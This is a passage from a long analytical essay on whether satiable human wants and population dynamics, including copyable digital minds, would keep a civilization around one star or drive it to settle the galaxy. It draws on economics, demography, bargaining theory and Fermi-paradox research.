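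The limit may also lie in human brains. Killingsworth found that people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74% of the link between income and how they felt. Nobody can have more than complete control of their life, so if money helps mainly by giving people more control, its benefits should run out. A civilization that redesigned its members' minds could remove that limit or lower it. It could probably also influence how satiable its members are through how it raises its children, since the share of people with unlimited wants varies from 8% to 39% between countries and has changed within one country over two decades.

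Better studies could narrow some of this uncertainty. Researchers could ask people at every level of wealth, including billionaires, the same questions on a scale with no upper limit, and follow those whose fortunes grow a hundredfold. They could also repeat Bain and Bongiorno's lottery with real prizes, letting winners refuse part of the money or give it anonymously to charity. Winners who refused money they could have donated would have no use for it, while those who donated it would have satisfied their wants for themselves but not their wants for others.

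On almost any of the estimates above, the resources of one star look sufficient to satisfy personal wants. To learn whether people would expand to other stars, researchers would also need to ask them how much they value a second happy planet that they will never visit, and then a thousandth, compared with the first. The answers would be better evidence on that question than a more precise estimate of η.

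## Whether population growth and mind copying cancel individual satiety

One star could meet the personal wants of the comfortable civilization's hundred billion members, but it might not be enough if the population grew. Total demand is N × d, where N is the number of people and d is the resources that satisfy one person. Satiable wants limit d but not N. A growing population can run out of land for houses even if nobody wants a second house or believes that more lives are better.

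### Growth against the speed of light

At 1% a year, a population grows 10¹¹-fold in about 2,500 years. If it began by using the whole output of one star, it would then need as many stars as a large galaxy contains, though light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

| Growth in demand | Time until one star's output becomes a galaxy's (10¹¹ stars) | Time until it becomes that of 10²² stars |
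|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 25,000 years | 51,000 years |
| 1% a year | 2,500 years | 5,100 years |
| 2% a year | 1,300 years | 2,600 years |
| Doubling every year | 37 years | 73 years |
| Doubling every month | 3 years | 6 years |

Supply can't keep up with exponential population growth, because reachable volume grows only with the cube of time. After t years of expansion at light speed, the volume grows by a fraction of about 3/t a year, which is 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million.

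Ivliev counts roughly 10,000 systems within 100 light years, so a frontier moving at light speed would enclose about t³/100 systems after t years. Suppose a civilization's energy use grows at 1% a year and it sends out settlers on the day it first uses its star's full output. About 1,800 years later, it would need all of the roughly 60 million systems behind its frontier, and after that it would be short of energy. The shortage would come a little sooner because the Milky Way's disc is thin, so the frontier would soon extend above and below it and enclose fewer systems than the formula gives.

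Dutil and Dumas (2009), in *Sustainability*, did a similar calculation for humanity, starting from an expected 17 trillion watts in 2010. After 466 years of 2% annual growth, humanity would use as much power as Earth receives from the Sun. It would match the Sun's whole output after 1,533 years and the Milky Way's after 2,729. Within about a century, waste heat would warm the planet at a rate of one watt per square metre, compared with 1.6 watts from the greenhouse gases people had already added. Dutil and Dumas conclude that a civilization has to stop growing within a few hundred years.

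More stars can postpone the end of population growth but can't prevent it. A civilization that lasts must either limit its numbers on purpose or let scarcity limit them. If it limits them on purpose, it could stop at one star as easily as at a billion. If it relies on scarcity, every star it reaches fills with people who soon need another, so it behaves like a civilization with linear values even though each member would be content with a modest share.

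### Minds that copy themselves

People take decades to raise children, so customs and laws have time to adapt to a growing population. Minds that run on computers could multiply much faster. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) predicted that cheap copying would make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again. He expected minds to reproduce quickly and wages to fall even as total wealth rose.

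Hanson (2016) works the idea out in detail in *The Age of Em*. An em is a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the signals in a particular person's brain and so has their memories and habits. Anyone who owns an em can copy it as easily as a file. As long as a copy earns more than its hardware and power cost, somebody has a reason to make another. The copies compete for work, which lowers their pay. Hanson estimates that by the time companies have scanned about 1,000 people, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. He expects the economy to double every few weeks.

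Economists call this outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Econlib (2009) quotes Hanson's estimate that the world's median income at the time of the article was about five times subsistence. That margin would disappear in about 160 years if population grew 1% a year faster than the economy, and in a little over two years if population doubled every year.

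Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, reach a similar result for digital minds in general and add that the minds' claims on public money would become "effectively insatiable". In their example, a basic income scheme pays $40,000 to each of 7.6 billion people. If a billion digital minds joined with an equal right to the money and doubled in number every year, everyone's payment would fall below $400 within ten years.

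Giving the minds modest wants wouldn't help much. Shulman and Bostrom point out that designers could make minds that want only something trivial, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. The universe already satisfies that wish, but each mind still needs hardware and power to keep existing, so its resource use, d, can't fall to zero.

Making minds more efficient would only delay the point at which a growing population needs more than one star. On Bostrom's estimate, one star could run 10²⁵ human-like minds. Starting from a hundred billion, a population that doubled every year would reach that number in 47 years. If every mind were ten million times more efficient, the population would reach the star's new limit in about 70 years. A ship that left then at light speed would take about four years to reach the nearest star, and by that time the population would need about 18 stars.

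*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating two ideas. One is that a single digital mind might benefit from resources far more than any human does. The other is that many ordinary minds might together have a stronger claim than humanity. The criticism is fair, but the second idea is enough to create pressure to use the resources of other stars, even if each mind's wants are limited.

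Very fast copying might delay expansion. Hanson expects the typical em to think about a thousand times faster than a human, and says slow physical transport would hugely discourage space travel. A trip to Alpha Centauri at half the speed of light takes almost nine years, which would feel like nearly nine thousand to such an em. In an economy that doubles every month, a probe that returned nothing before it arrived would have to return about 4×10³¹ times the original investment to match investing at home. A population like this would fill its own planetary system first and turn outward only when growth at home slowed, which Hanson roughly estimates might happen after a year or two.

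### Richer countries, smaller families

An Econlib post about Hanson's book calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological people, though it accepts that the model could fit minds that can be copied like software. Families have generally become smaller as countries have become richer. According to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, women had about four children each in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now.

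The world's fertility may already be too low to keep the population steady. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put it at no more than 2.19 children per woman in 2026. Replacement level, the fertility at which each generation is as large as the last, is about 2.20 worldwide because some girls die before they can become mothers and slightly more boys than girls are born. The United Nations estimates fertility at 2.23 for the same year. The economists admit that the difference between 2.19 and 2.20 is well within the margin of error, but they found a downward long-term trend in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied.

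Fertility is also low outside rich countries. In 2025 it was 0.87 children per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico. At Thailand's rate, each generation would be well under half the size of the one before.

The world's population will keep growing for some time because so many people are now of childbearing age. The UN expects it to peak at 10.29 billion in 2084, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about nine billion around 2056. Between 2015 and 2024, the UN moved closer to their view by cutting its projection for 2100 from 11.21 billion to 10.18 billion. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% probability that the population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

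Energy demand might level off too. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) forecasts that the world will use 672 exajoules (6.72×10²⁰ joules) of primary energy in 2060, about 1% more than now, while the UN expects 1.8 billion more people by then. Energy use per person would fall by about 17%. Some of that fall would come from electric machines that waste less energy, so it's weak evidence that people's wants will be satisfied.

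These trends are the best evidence that a rich civilization can stop growing without anyone forcing it to, but they may depend on conditions that won't last. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick speculate that modern societies make large families more expensive while making it easier to remain childless. In the comfortable civilization, machines could do most of the work of raising a child, and a career might no longer compete with a family.

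Longer lives would also add people, but low fertility would still limit the total. If nobody in the comfortable civilization ever died and women averaged 1.5 children, each generation would be three quarters the size of the last, and the population would level off at about four times its original size. It would grow without limit only if women averaged at least two children, and two is slightly below today's replacement level.

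### The minority that keeps growing

The usual reply is that fertility differs between families. If some families consistently have many children and pass the habit on, their descendants will eventually make up most of the population, and average fertility will rise again.

Suppose ten billion people are alive, and 99.9% of them belong to a majority whose women have 1.5 children each. The other ten million belong to a minority whose women have four. Assume that replacement level is 2.1, that a generation is 30 years and that every child follows its parents' example.

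| Years from now | Majority | Minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.99 billion | 10 million | 10 billion |
| 90 | 3.6 billion | 69 million | 3.7 billion |
| 180 | 1.3 billion | 480 million | 1.8 billion |
| 270 | 480 million | 3.3 billion | 3.8 billion |
| 360 | 180 million | 23 billion | 23 billion |

The total population would shrink for about two centuries, much as the UN's critics now predict. The minority would overtake the majority after about 210 years. A long decline in the total is therefore poor evidence that growth has stopped for good.

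The weak point is the assumption that every child follows its parents. If a share r of the minority's children keep its habits, each woman has 4r such children. The minority grows only if 4r is above 2.1, so it would shrink if slightly under half of its children adopted the majority's way of life. Bostrom and colleagues cite studies suggesting that traits associated with larger families are partly heritable in modern populations. But fertility has fallen in nearly every country within two generations, far faster than genes could have changed, so culture matters more than genes at present.

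Bostrom (2009) argues that Malthus would eventually be proved right if people's social and economic surroundings stayed as they are now. Selection needs the same traits to lead to larger families for many generations, and the modern world changes too quickly for that. A comfortable civilization that had finished inventing things and lived around one star for a million years might be stable enough, so it could be more exposed to this kind of selection than we are.

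Digital copying removes the weak point. An exact copy of a mind that wants to copy itself has the same desire, so r starts at 1. If one mind in a population of a hundred billion doubled its line every year while the number of other minds stayed constant, its copies would outnumber the rest in 37 years. Experience could change some copies' wishes, but the line could grow even if most copies lost interest. If each willing mind made ten copies a year and nine of them lost interest, the number of willing copiers would still double every year.

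Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how uncontrolled evolution could gradually eliminate the kinds of beings people care about, even while minds remained complex and intelligent. It argues that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. By the same logic, minds content with few descendants would become a shrinking share of the population as minds that wanted more multiplied, even if contentment made for much better lives.

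Those who don't multiply much might still do well. *Racing Toward the Spike* quotes Hanson's advice that a mind with savings should limit its copying, because its few descendants could then become fabulously rich. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post, makes a similar point about biological humans, who should prosper if they own capital, keep it safe and don't multiply too much. A satisfied minority could therefore keep its star and its comforts, but its limited wants wouldn't stop copiers from using the other stars.

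### Rules about who may reproduce

Some societies have limited their numbers. Dutil and Dumas describe Tikopia, a small Pacific island inhabited for about three thousand years. The first settlers cut down forests and depleted the fish. Their descendants changed how they farmed and, between about 1000 and 1800, kept the population near 1,300 through abortion, infanticide and a rule that only first-born sons could have children. Dutil and Dumas infer that lasting civilizations would have zero growth and little pressure to colonize the Galaxy.

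Tikopia shows that a community can stop growing when it reaches the limit of its resources, though doing so caused terrible suffering. It doesn't show that a civilization of billions could do the same. On an island of 1,300 people, everyone knows who has had a baby, and a baby can't have children of its own for many years.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that people would accept limits on human reproduction if it worked like copying. If anyone could put garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, governments would soon have to restrict this or their welfare systems would go bankrupt. Governments might require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or issue a fixed number of permits. People who copied themselves might have to share their vote with the copies, so that nobody could win an election by creating copies to vote for them. Applying such rules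 to digital minds would not discriminate against them, since humans with the same abilities would face the same rules.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a version of the bond. Anyone creating a mind would first set aside enough money to give it a good life without further help. While the economy was growing, the government could also allow some copies without a bond, as long as population grew no faster than output.

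The choice of who pays matters a great deal for the stars:

| Who pays for a new mind | What limits the number of minds | Reason to take more stars |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The fund running out | Strong, because the fund always needs more |
| The mind itself, through work | Wages falling to the cost of hardware | Strong, because every star supports more workers |
| Its maker, in advance | The wealth of the makers | Strong for makers who want many descendants |
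| Its maker, within a fixed quota | The quota | None from population growth |

A bond keeps the new minds out of poverty. But someone who wanted a trillion descendants could still have them by settling enough stars to support them, and the bond would give her a reason to settle those stars. Only a limit on how many minds people may create, or on how many stars they may settle, removes the pressure to expand.

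Bonds would become more expensive over time, though. If a mind costs $100 a year to run and investments return 5% after inflation, a $2,000 bond is enough to run it forever. If the return falls to 0.1%, the bond has to be $100,000. Economic growth must slow as a civilization ages, so returns would probably fall, and population growth under this rule would slow with them. The population might still grow until every reachable star was in use.

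Any rule also has to be enforced against people who would gain by breaking it. Hanson thinks strong global coordination could stop mass copying, but that it would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. Bostrom and colleagues agree that only global coordination could prevent the poverty Hanson describes. A single country that allowed free copying would soon have more workers than all the others, and possibly more soldiers. Enforcement would be harder still for a civilization spread over many stars, because one group that escaped the rule might settle the remaining stars.

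Designers could make enforcement easier by choosing what the minds want. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that support the rules and pass that support on to their successors. They also ask whether it is wrong to engineer a mind's wishes so precisely that it is bound to consent. Many people would object if parents engineered their children's genes this way. But if designers refuse to do it, selection will shape what the population wants, favouring the minds that copy themselves most.

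An agreement between humans and digital minds might leave few stars unused, even if humans want little. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources: everything for humans, everything for digital minds, or 99.99% for digital minds and 0.01% for humans. They think the third would be at least 90% as good as the first from an ordinary human point of view, because humans could satisfy nearly all their wants with 0.01%. If there were 10²² stars to divide, humans would get 10¹⁸. Humans could easily accept such a division because their wants are limited, but digital minds would use the remaining stars.

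### Evidence on who will multiply

Researchers could learn more about biological population growth from families than from national averages. They would need to follow the children and grandchildren of unusually large families, including those who had left their parents' religion or country, and count how many of each woman's children went on to have large families themselves. If that number stays below about two in every large-family group, the groups will fade into the majority and a rich population will probably go on shrinking. If it stays well above two for several generations in even one group, the falling national averages of the 2020s are a poor guide to the year 2500.

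For digital minds, much depends on how easily someone could copy them in secret. Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁵ minds per star implies that each mind uses about 40 watts. A billion hidden copies would then need 40 billion watts, the output of about 40 large power stations, which would be hard for inspectors to miss. At the Landauer limit and the present temperature of space, the same billion minds would run on about three kilowatts, roughly what an electric kettle uses. A civilization that came close to that limit would have to monitor every computer or be sure that nobody wanted to break a rule against copying.

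Laws could decide who pays to support copies before anyone builds minds that can be copied. If each copy can claim public support as soon as it exists, people can make copies at everyone else's expense, and the population will grow for as long as anyone wants more copies. If copiers must pay the full cost and stay within a quota, a civilization of satiable people could remain around one star even if copying takes only seconds.

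## Whether one insatiable group is enough

Even if a quota on new minds stopped population growth, it would not make everybody content with one star. In every country that Bain and Bongiorno surveyed, at least 8% of participants chose the $100 billion prize. Probably few of them were thinking of galaxies, but a civilization of a hundred billion people would very likely include some total utilitarians, some explorers and some people who want to get away from everyone else.

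Suppose that one in a million members of the comfortable civilization wants to settle other stars. With equal shares of its 10¹⁶ watts, those 100,000 people would together have ten billion watts. In about five days, that adds up to the kinetic energy of a ten-kilogram probe travelling at 10% of light speed. If the probe could copy itself, the galaxy would fill up even if everyone else stayed home.

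One insatiable want in an otherwise contented person could have the same effect as an insatiable group. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that if people in a very rich society decide deliberately how to use the cosmos, most of it will go to satisfying the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. Those preferences need not be benevolent. Someone might want to collect galaxies for their own sake, fill them with shrines to himself, or have more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival.

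### Who reaches the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson asked how settlers would behave after a long period of expansion. In his model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Some seeds break down or hit dust on the way. If on average one in A seeds survives the trip, a colony that launches N seeds can expect N/A new colonies, provided nobody else gets there first.

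Suppose each colony launches 1,000 seeds and ten survive, so the colonists multiply tenfold in every generation. A colony that launched as soon as it had built 100 seeds would expect only one survivor, but that seed would set out earlier than the others. Its descendants would pull ahead even though they did not multiply. This competition would continue until nobody could go faster without dying out. Hanson concludes that at a stable frontier, only one seed from each oasis survives on average to colonize another.

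Colonists who linger therefore fall behind those who move on sooner. If two factions both travel at half the speed of light and stop every 100 light years, one that stays at each star for a century advances at a third of light speed, while one that stays for a thousand years advances at a twelfth. The faster faction would reach a star 100,000 light years from home 900,000 years before the slower one.

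Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly unburned. Colonists left behind would hurry to catch up with the frontier instead of building lasting civilizations. Even a wave of pure expanders might therefore leave large regions quiet and full of unused resources. He admits that his model neglects slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who might later use what the first wave left.

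The model assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that each colony chooses its own strategy, and that nobody enforces ownership of unclaimed stars. If so, the majority's preferences have little influence on who is at the frontier. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, apply similar reasoning to whole civilizations. Even if each one has only a tiny chance of expanding quickly and steadily, the few that do could have a vastly disproportionate effect on the universe. They point out that species, cultures and organizations on Earth have tended to spread into empty territory whenever they could. This evidence comes from creatures that natural selection had already shaped, but selection at the frontier can work with only a few colonists who want to go.

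### Expanding first and spending later

Settlers who care about things other than speed can avoid falling behind by waiting to act on their other values.

Suppose two groups set out from neighbouring stars at the same time. One wants only to spread. The other wants the stars to support happy people, so it sends the same probes at the same speed, with an added instruction to start creating happy lives once there is nowhere left to go. A probe that can build factories on its own already carries an enormous amount of information, so one more instruction adds almost nothing to its mass. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the second group would be a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of ten billion light years, which is far less than the difference random delays would make.

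Cosmic expansion limits the territory within reach and so ends the race, which even that handicap would eventually decide if the territory were unlimited. The instruction is also likely to survive the trip, because machines can compare copies of their data and correct errors far more reliably than living things can with their genes. As unclaimed galaxies ran out, the welfare-minded group could stop burning planetary systems for a little extra speed and use the remaining ones for happy lives.

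This plan requires foresight from whoever launches the first probes and billions of years of self-control from the machines. A settled star must also be fairly easy to defend, since a group that had to turn everything into weapons would have nothing left for welfare. If these conditions hold, selection determines who expands but has little effect on what they do with the stars afterwards.

A group that wanted the stars left untouched could try the same strategy, sending probes only to guard each star. But to keep pace, its probes would have to use up material at every stop to build the next batch. Settlers who want to increase welfare can accept that loss because it lets them reach more resources, but a group that values wilderness would be destroying part of what it wants to protect. A group that already has enough would have no reason to compete unless it feared what the winners would do.

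### Dividing 10²⁰ stars

Groups can also bargain. Suppose a satisfied group and a linear group are equally powerful and have 10²⁰ stars to divide. The satisfied group values R stars at R/(R + 1), and the linear group values them at R. If they can't agree, both lose everything to a third group that would use every star.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases: choose the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. If the satisfied group takes x stars, the product is

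x/(x + 1) × (10²⁰ − x).

It is largest when x² + 2x = 10²⁰, which makes x about ten billion.

| Stars for the satisfied group | Satisfied group's value, as a share of its ceiling | Linear group's value, as a share of its best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 10¹⁰ (Nash's rule) | 99.99999999% | 99.99999999% |
| 5×10¹⁹ (equal shares) | all but two parts in 10²⁰ | 50% |

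The satisfied group can give up nearly all the resources and lose little that it values, so the compromise is to expand to practically every star. Forethought gives a similar example, in which people who want a common-sense utopia take the Milky Way and total utilitarians take all the other galaxies. Both groups then get a future close to the best they can imagine.

The result is very different if the first group wants the stars left empty. If its value is proportional to the number of empty stars, both groups want the same stars equally badly, and half of them stay empty under Nash's rule. If a single settlement would destroy all the value for the first group, no division helps, and under the rule the two groups would toss a coin for all the stars.

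Many people would be in between, wanting both a comfortable life and some wilderness. Suppose that comfort is worth 1 to the group and an empty sky is worth w. If a share e of the stars stays empty, the product is roughly (1 + we)(1 − e). When w is below 1, the product is largest if no stars stay empty. When w is 2, it is largest if a quarter of them do. So this bargain would save some wilderness only if the group cared more about an empty sky than about its own comfort.

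Ownership could protect the wilderness better. If each group already held half the stars securely, people with a mild preference for wilderness could leave their half alone until somebody offered them something they liked more. A group with no such preference would trade its stars for very little. It would lose only a ten-billionth of its value by giving up all but ten billion of them, so it should trade the rest for any promise that reduced its risk of destruction by more than that.

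Forethought sees much less room for trade between two groups with linear values, because each wants the same resources for a different purpose. An exception is when one use can serve both, as when people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom agree to create beings with plenty of both. Deals may also be easier to make while people are poor, when a comfortable life may be most of what they want. Once they are rich, their remaining wants may be linear and much harder to satisfy.

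A satisfied majority might also refuse to bargain. Forethought warns that under majority rule, people can ban things they don't especially value but a minority values highly. Interstellar settlement fits that description well, because a satisfied majority would lose almost nothing by banning it.

### Threats and the temptation to fight

Forethought's main worry about bargaining is threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless people who do care hand over resources. On views that give bad things much more weight than good ones, the future could lose most of its value even if people spent only a small share of resources carrying out such threats. Forethought also doubts that every side would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

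A satisfied group could be dangerous because it would lose almost nothing by wrecking a galaxy it had no use for, while the linear group would lose 10¹¹ stars. The satisfied group could use this threat to defend its small share or to extort things other than stars.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how AI might reduce conflict over resources, offers a more hopeful argument. If two sides start with equal shares and the total grows a thousandfold, keeping equal shares raises the natural logarithm of each side's resources by 6.9. A side that grabbed 90% of the new total would raise its own by 7.5. Most of the benefit comes from growth, so fighting for the larger share risks a lot for a small gain. The essay adds that some desires are satiable, which makes further gains worth even less.

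For the 10²⁰ stars, the size of this effect depends heavily on a group's values. Suppose a group that is sure of half the stars can try for 90%, at some risk of losing everything. With value R/(R + 1), the attempt is worthwhile only if the risk is below about one in 10²⁰. The limit rises to 1.3% with logarithmic value and 44% with linear value. Satiety would therefore remove almost all of one side's temptation to fight without reducing the other's.

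The essay lists relative wealth, power over others and security as limits to its argument. It claims that a defence can be stable even if one side has far more resources, but doesn't explain why. The Nash bargain depends heavily on that claim, because the linear group ends up with ten billion times as many stars as the satisfied one. Seizing the satisfied group's stars would add only a ten-billionth to what the linear group has, so a modest deterrent might be enough. But a group with linear values wants even the smallest gain, and the deterrent would have to last as long as the bargain.

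### What a central authority could enforce

A satisfied majority could instead forbid anyone to leave. Its government could inspect launchers and watch for the flash of a departure. The faster a probe travelled, the harder it would be to stop after launch. A pursuer that left a year later at half the speed of light would take three months to catch a probe travelling at 10% of light speed. If the probe was travelling at 99% of light speed, even a laser pulse fired a year after launch would take 99 years to reach it.

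A fugitive probe has to stop somewhere to copy itself. Pursuers that left a year later at the same speed would arrive a year after it landed, while the new colony was still small. So an authority can tolerate some escapes if it sees every launch and knows where each probe is going. But each pursuit would take the authority's own machines farther out, and stationing guards beforehand would mean putting them around every star, like Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes.

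If one undetected escape is enough to defeat the ban, the yearly chance of such an escape must stay below about one in 1.4 billion for the ban to have an even chance of lasting a billion years. If the ban covers a thousand inhabited systems, the limit for each system is a thousand times lower.

Hanson and colleagues expect coordination over such distances and times to be difficult, and say that without it, local halts rarely stop a process from spreading on a very large scale. Forethought thinks superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible. Both could be right, because a contract that machines enforce around one star may be much easier to maintain than one that spans a thousand stars, where exchanging a message takes decades.

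### Stars that others will claim

Even a ban that worked perfectly would apply only to the civilization that imposed it. Hanson and colleagues estimate that "loud" civilizations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they control, already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

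If they are right, nobody will get all of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's affectable universe, and aliens will probably claim any that humanity leaves alone within a few billion years. Someone who has enough around one star may not mind, as long as the aliens are harmless. But people who want a permanent wilderness can't get one by staying at home. For people with linear values, the loss from staying depends on what the aliens do with the stars. It would be very small if they used them almost as well as humans would.

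### Contentment and the silent sky

Astronomers have seen no sign of other civilizations. Some writers think this is because civilizations are content with what they have, and *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* makes this kind of argument. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) points out that Haqq-Misra and Baum's sustainability solution rules out only civilizations that expand exponentially, so others may exist.

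Suppose each civilization independently has a 99% chance that it, and every group within it, stays satisfied. With a hundred civilizations in the galaxy, the chance that none of them expands is 37%. With a thousand, it is about one in 23,000. A mechanism that worked 99% of the time would therefore do little to explain why we see no signs of other civilizations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, make the same objection to theories that civilizations hide or destroy themselves.

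The best reply is that civilizations may not be independent. Hanson's 1998 paper quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves once they have powerful enough weapons, so only peaceful ones live long enough to settle much of the galaxy. But they admitted that this peacefulness must extend "with very high precision, to every state and every individual within the civilization". Self-destruction would also not eliminate peaceful expanders, such as nonviolent total utilitarians.

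Sandberg and colleagues think the silence needs no such mechanism. In their example, the chance of a civilization arising around a star is the product of nine factors. If each factor is exactly 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7×10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the expected number is still about 100, but the chance that the galaxy is empty is 21%.

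"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" bases its main estimate on the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation and the share of planets with life. Its uncertainty about how often life begins spans about 200 powers of ten. Before accounting for the lack of any sign of other civilizations, it gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for it changes these to 53–99.6% for the galaxy and 39–85% for the observable universe. The highest figures come from treating the absence of settlers as evidence, so they depend on assuming that other civilizations would have spread.

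Given these figures, the silence is weak evidence for contentment. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the idea that some law of social development makes every civilization content. If the idea is true, the sky will certainly be silent. If it is false, and any other civilization in the galaxy would have spread visibly, the sky will be silent only if we are alone, which has a 52% chance. Seeing nothing then raises the 1% to only 1.9%. If the same person had started out thinking that the chance of being alone was one in a million, seeing nothing would raise the 1% to 99.99%.

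Hanson and colleagues argue that expanding civilizations exist but are too far away to see. They start from how early humanity appeared. If life has to pass n very unlikely steps to reach our level, the chance that it succeeds on a planet grows as the nth power of the time available. With their middle estimate of six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so most civilizations should appear far in the future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early appearance by proposing that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, so a civilization like ours can arise only before they arrive. These civilizations travel almost as fast as their light, so most places from which they could be seen would already be under their control.

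If every civilization stayed at home, there would be no such deadline, and our early arrival would need another explanation. Planets around small, long-lived stars might be uninhabitable. Hanson and colleagues answer that this would explain our early arrival only if almost all such stars were unsuitable, which seems unlikely if advanced life can arise in many ways.

Their model also limits how many contented neighbours we can have. It assumes that quiet civilizations last a million years on average and that some become loud. If we expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy, fewer than about one in 10,000 can become loud. If we expect one to be active today, it must be fewer than one in ten million. Those that never become loud could be content or extinct.

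### What astronomers could look for

Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence mostly suggests that life rarely begins. Finding life on Mars that arose separately from life on Earth would undermine that conclusion and make contentment, or some later obstacle, a more likely explanation.

| Observation | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| No life on thousands of Earth-like planets | Civilizations are rare |
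| Several old civilizations, each around one star | Most civilizations are content |
| Many long circular arcs across the sky, marking the borders of slightly altered regions | Loud civilizations exist but change their surroundings subtly |
| Ancient machines on the Moon | Civilizations expand quietly |

A survey of waste heat from 100,000 galaxies found none with a civilization using more than 85% of the galaxy's starlight. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts that such conspicuous civilizations are rare or absent, but waste-heat surveys would miss the quiet machines it proposes. It favours searching for alien artifacts, for example by examining detailed images of the Moon, as Davies and Wagner proposed. A confirmed artifact would show that at least one civilization had sent machines to other stars. This would count against both the idea that we are alone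 and the idea that every civilization is content with limited resources.

The best evidence for contentment would be a civilization that had lived around one star for millions of years despite having the technology to leave. Its age would matter more than its size, because a young civilization might not have left yet. Even then, astronomers would have to check that it had not posted guards around the neighbouring stars.
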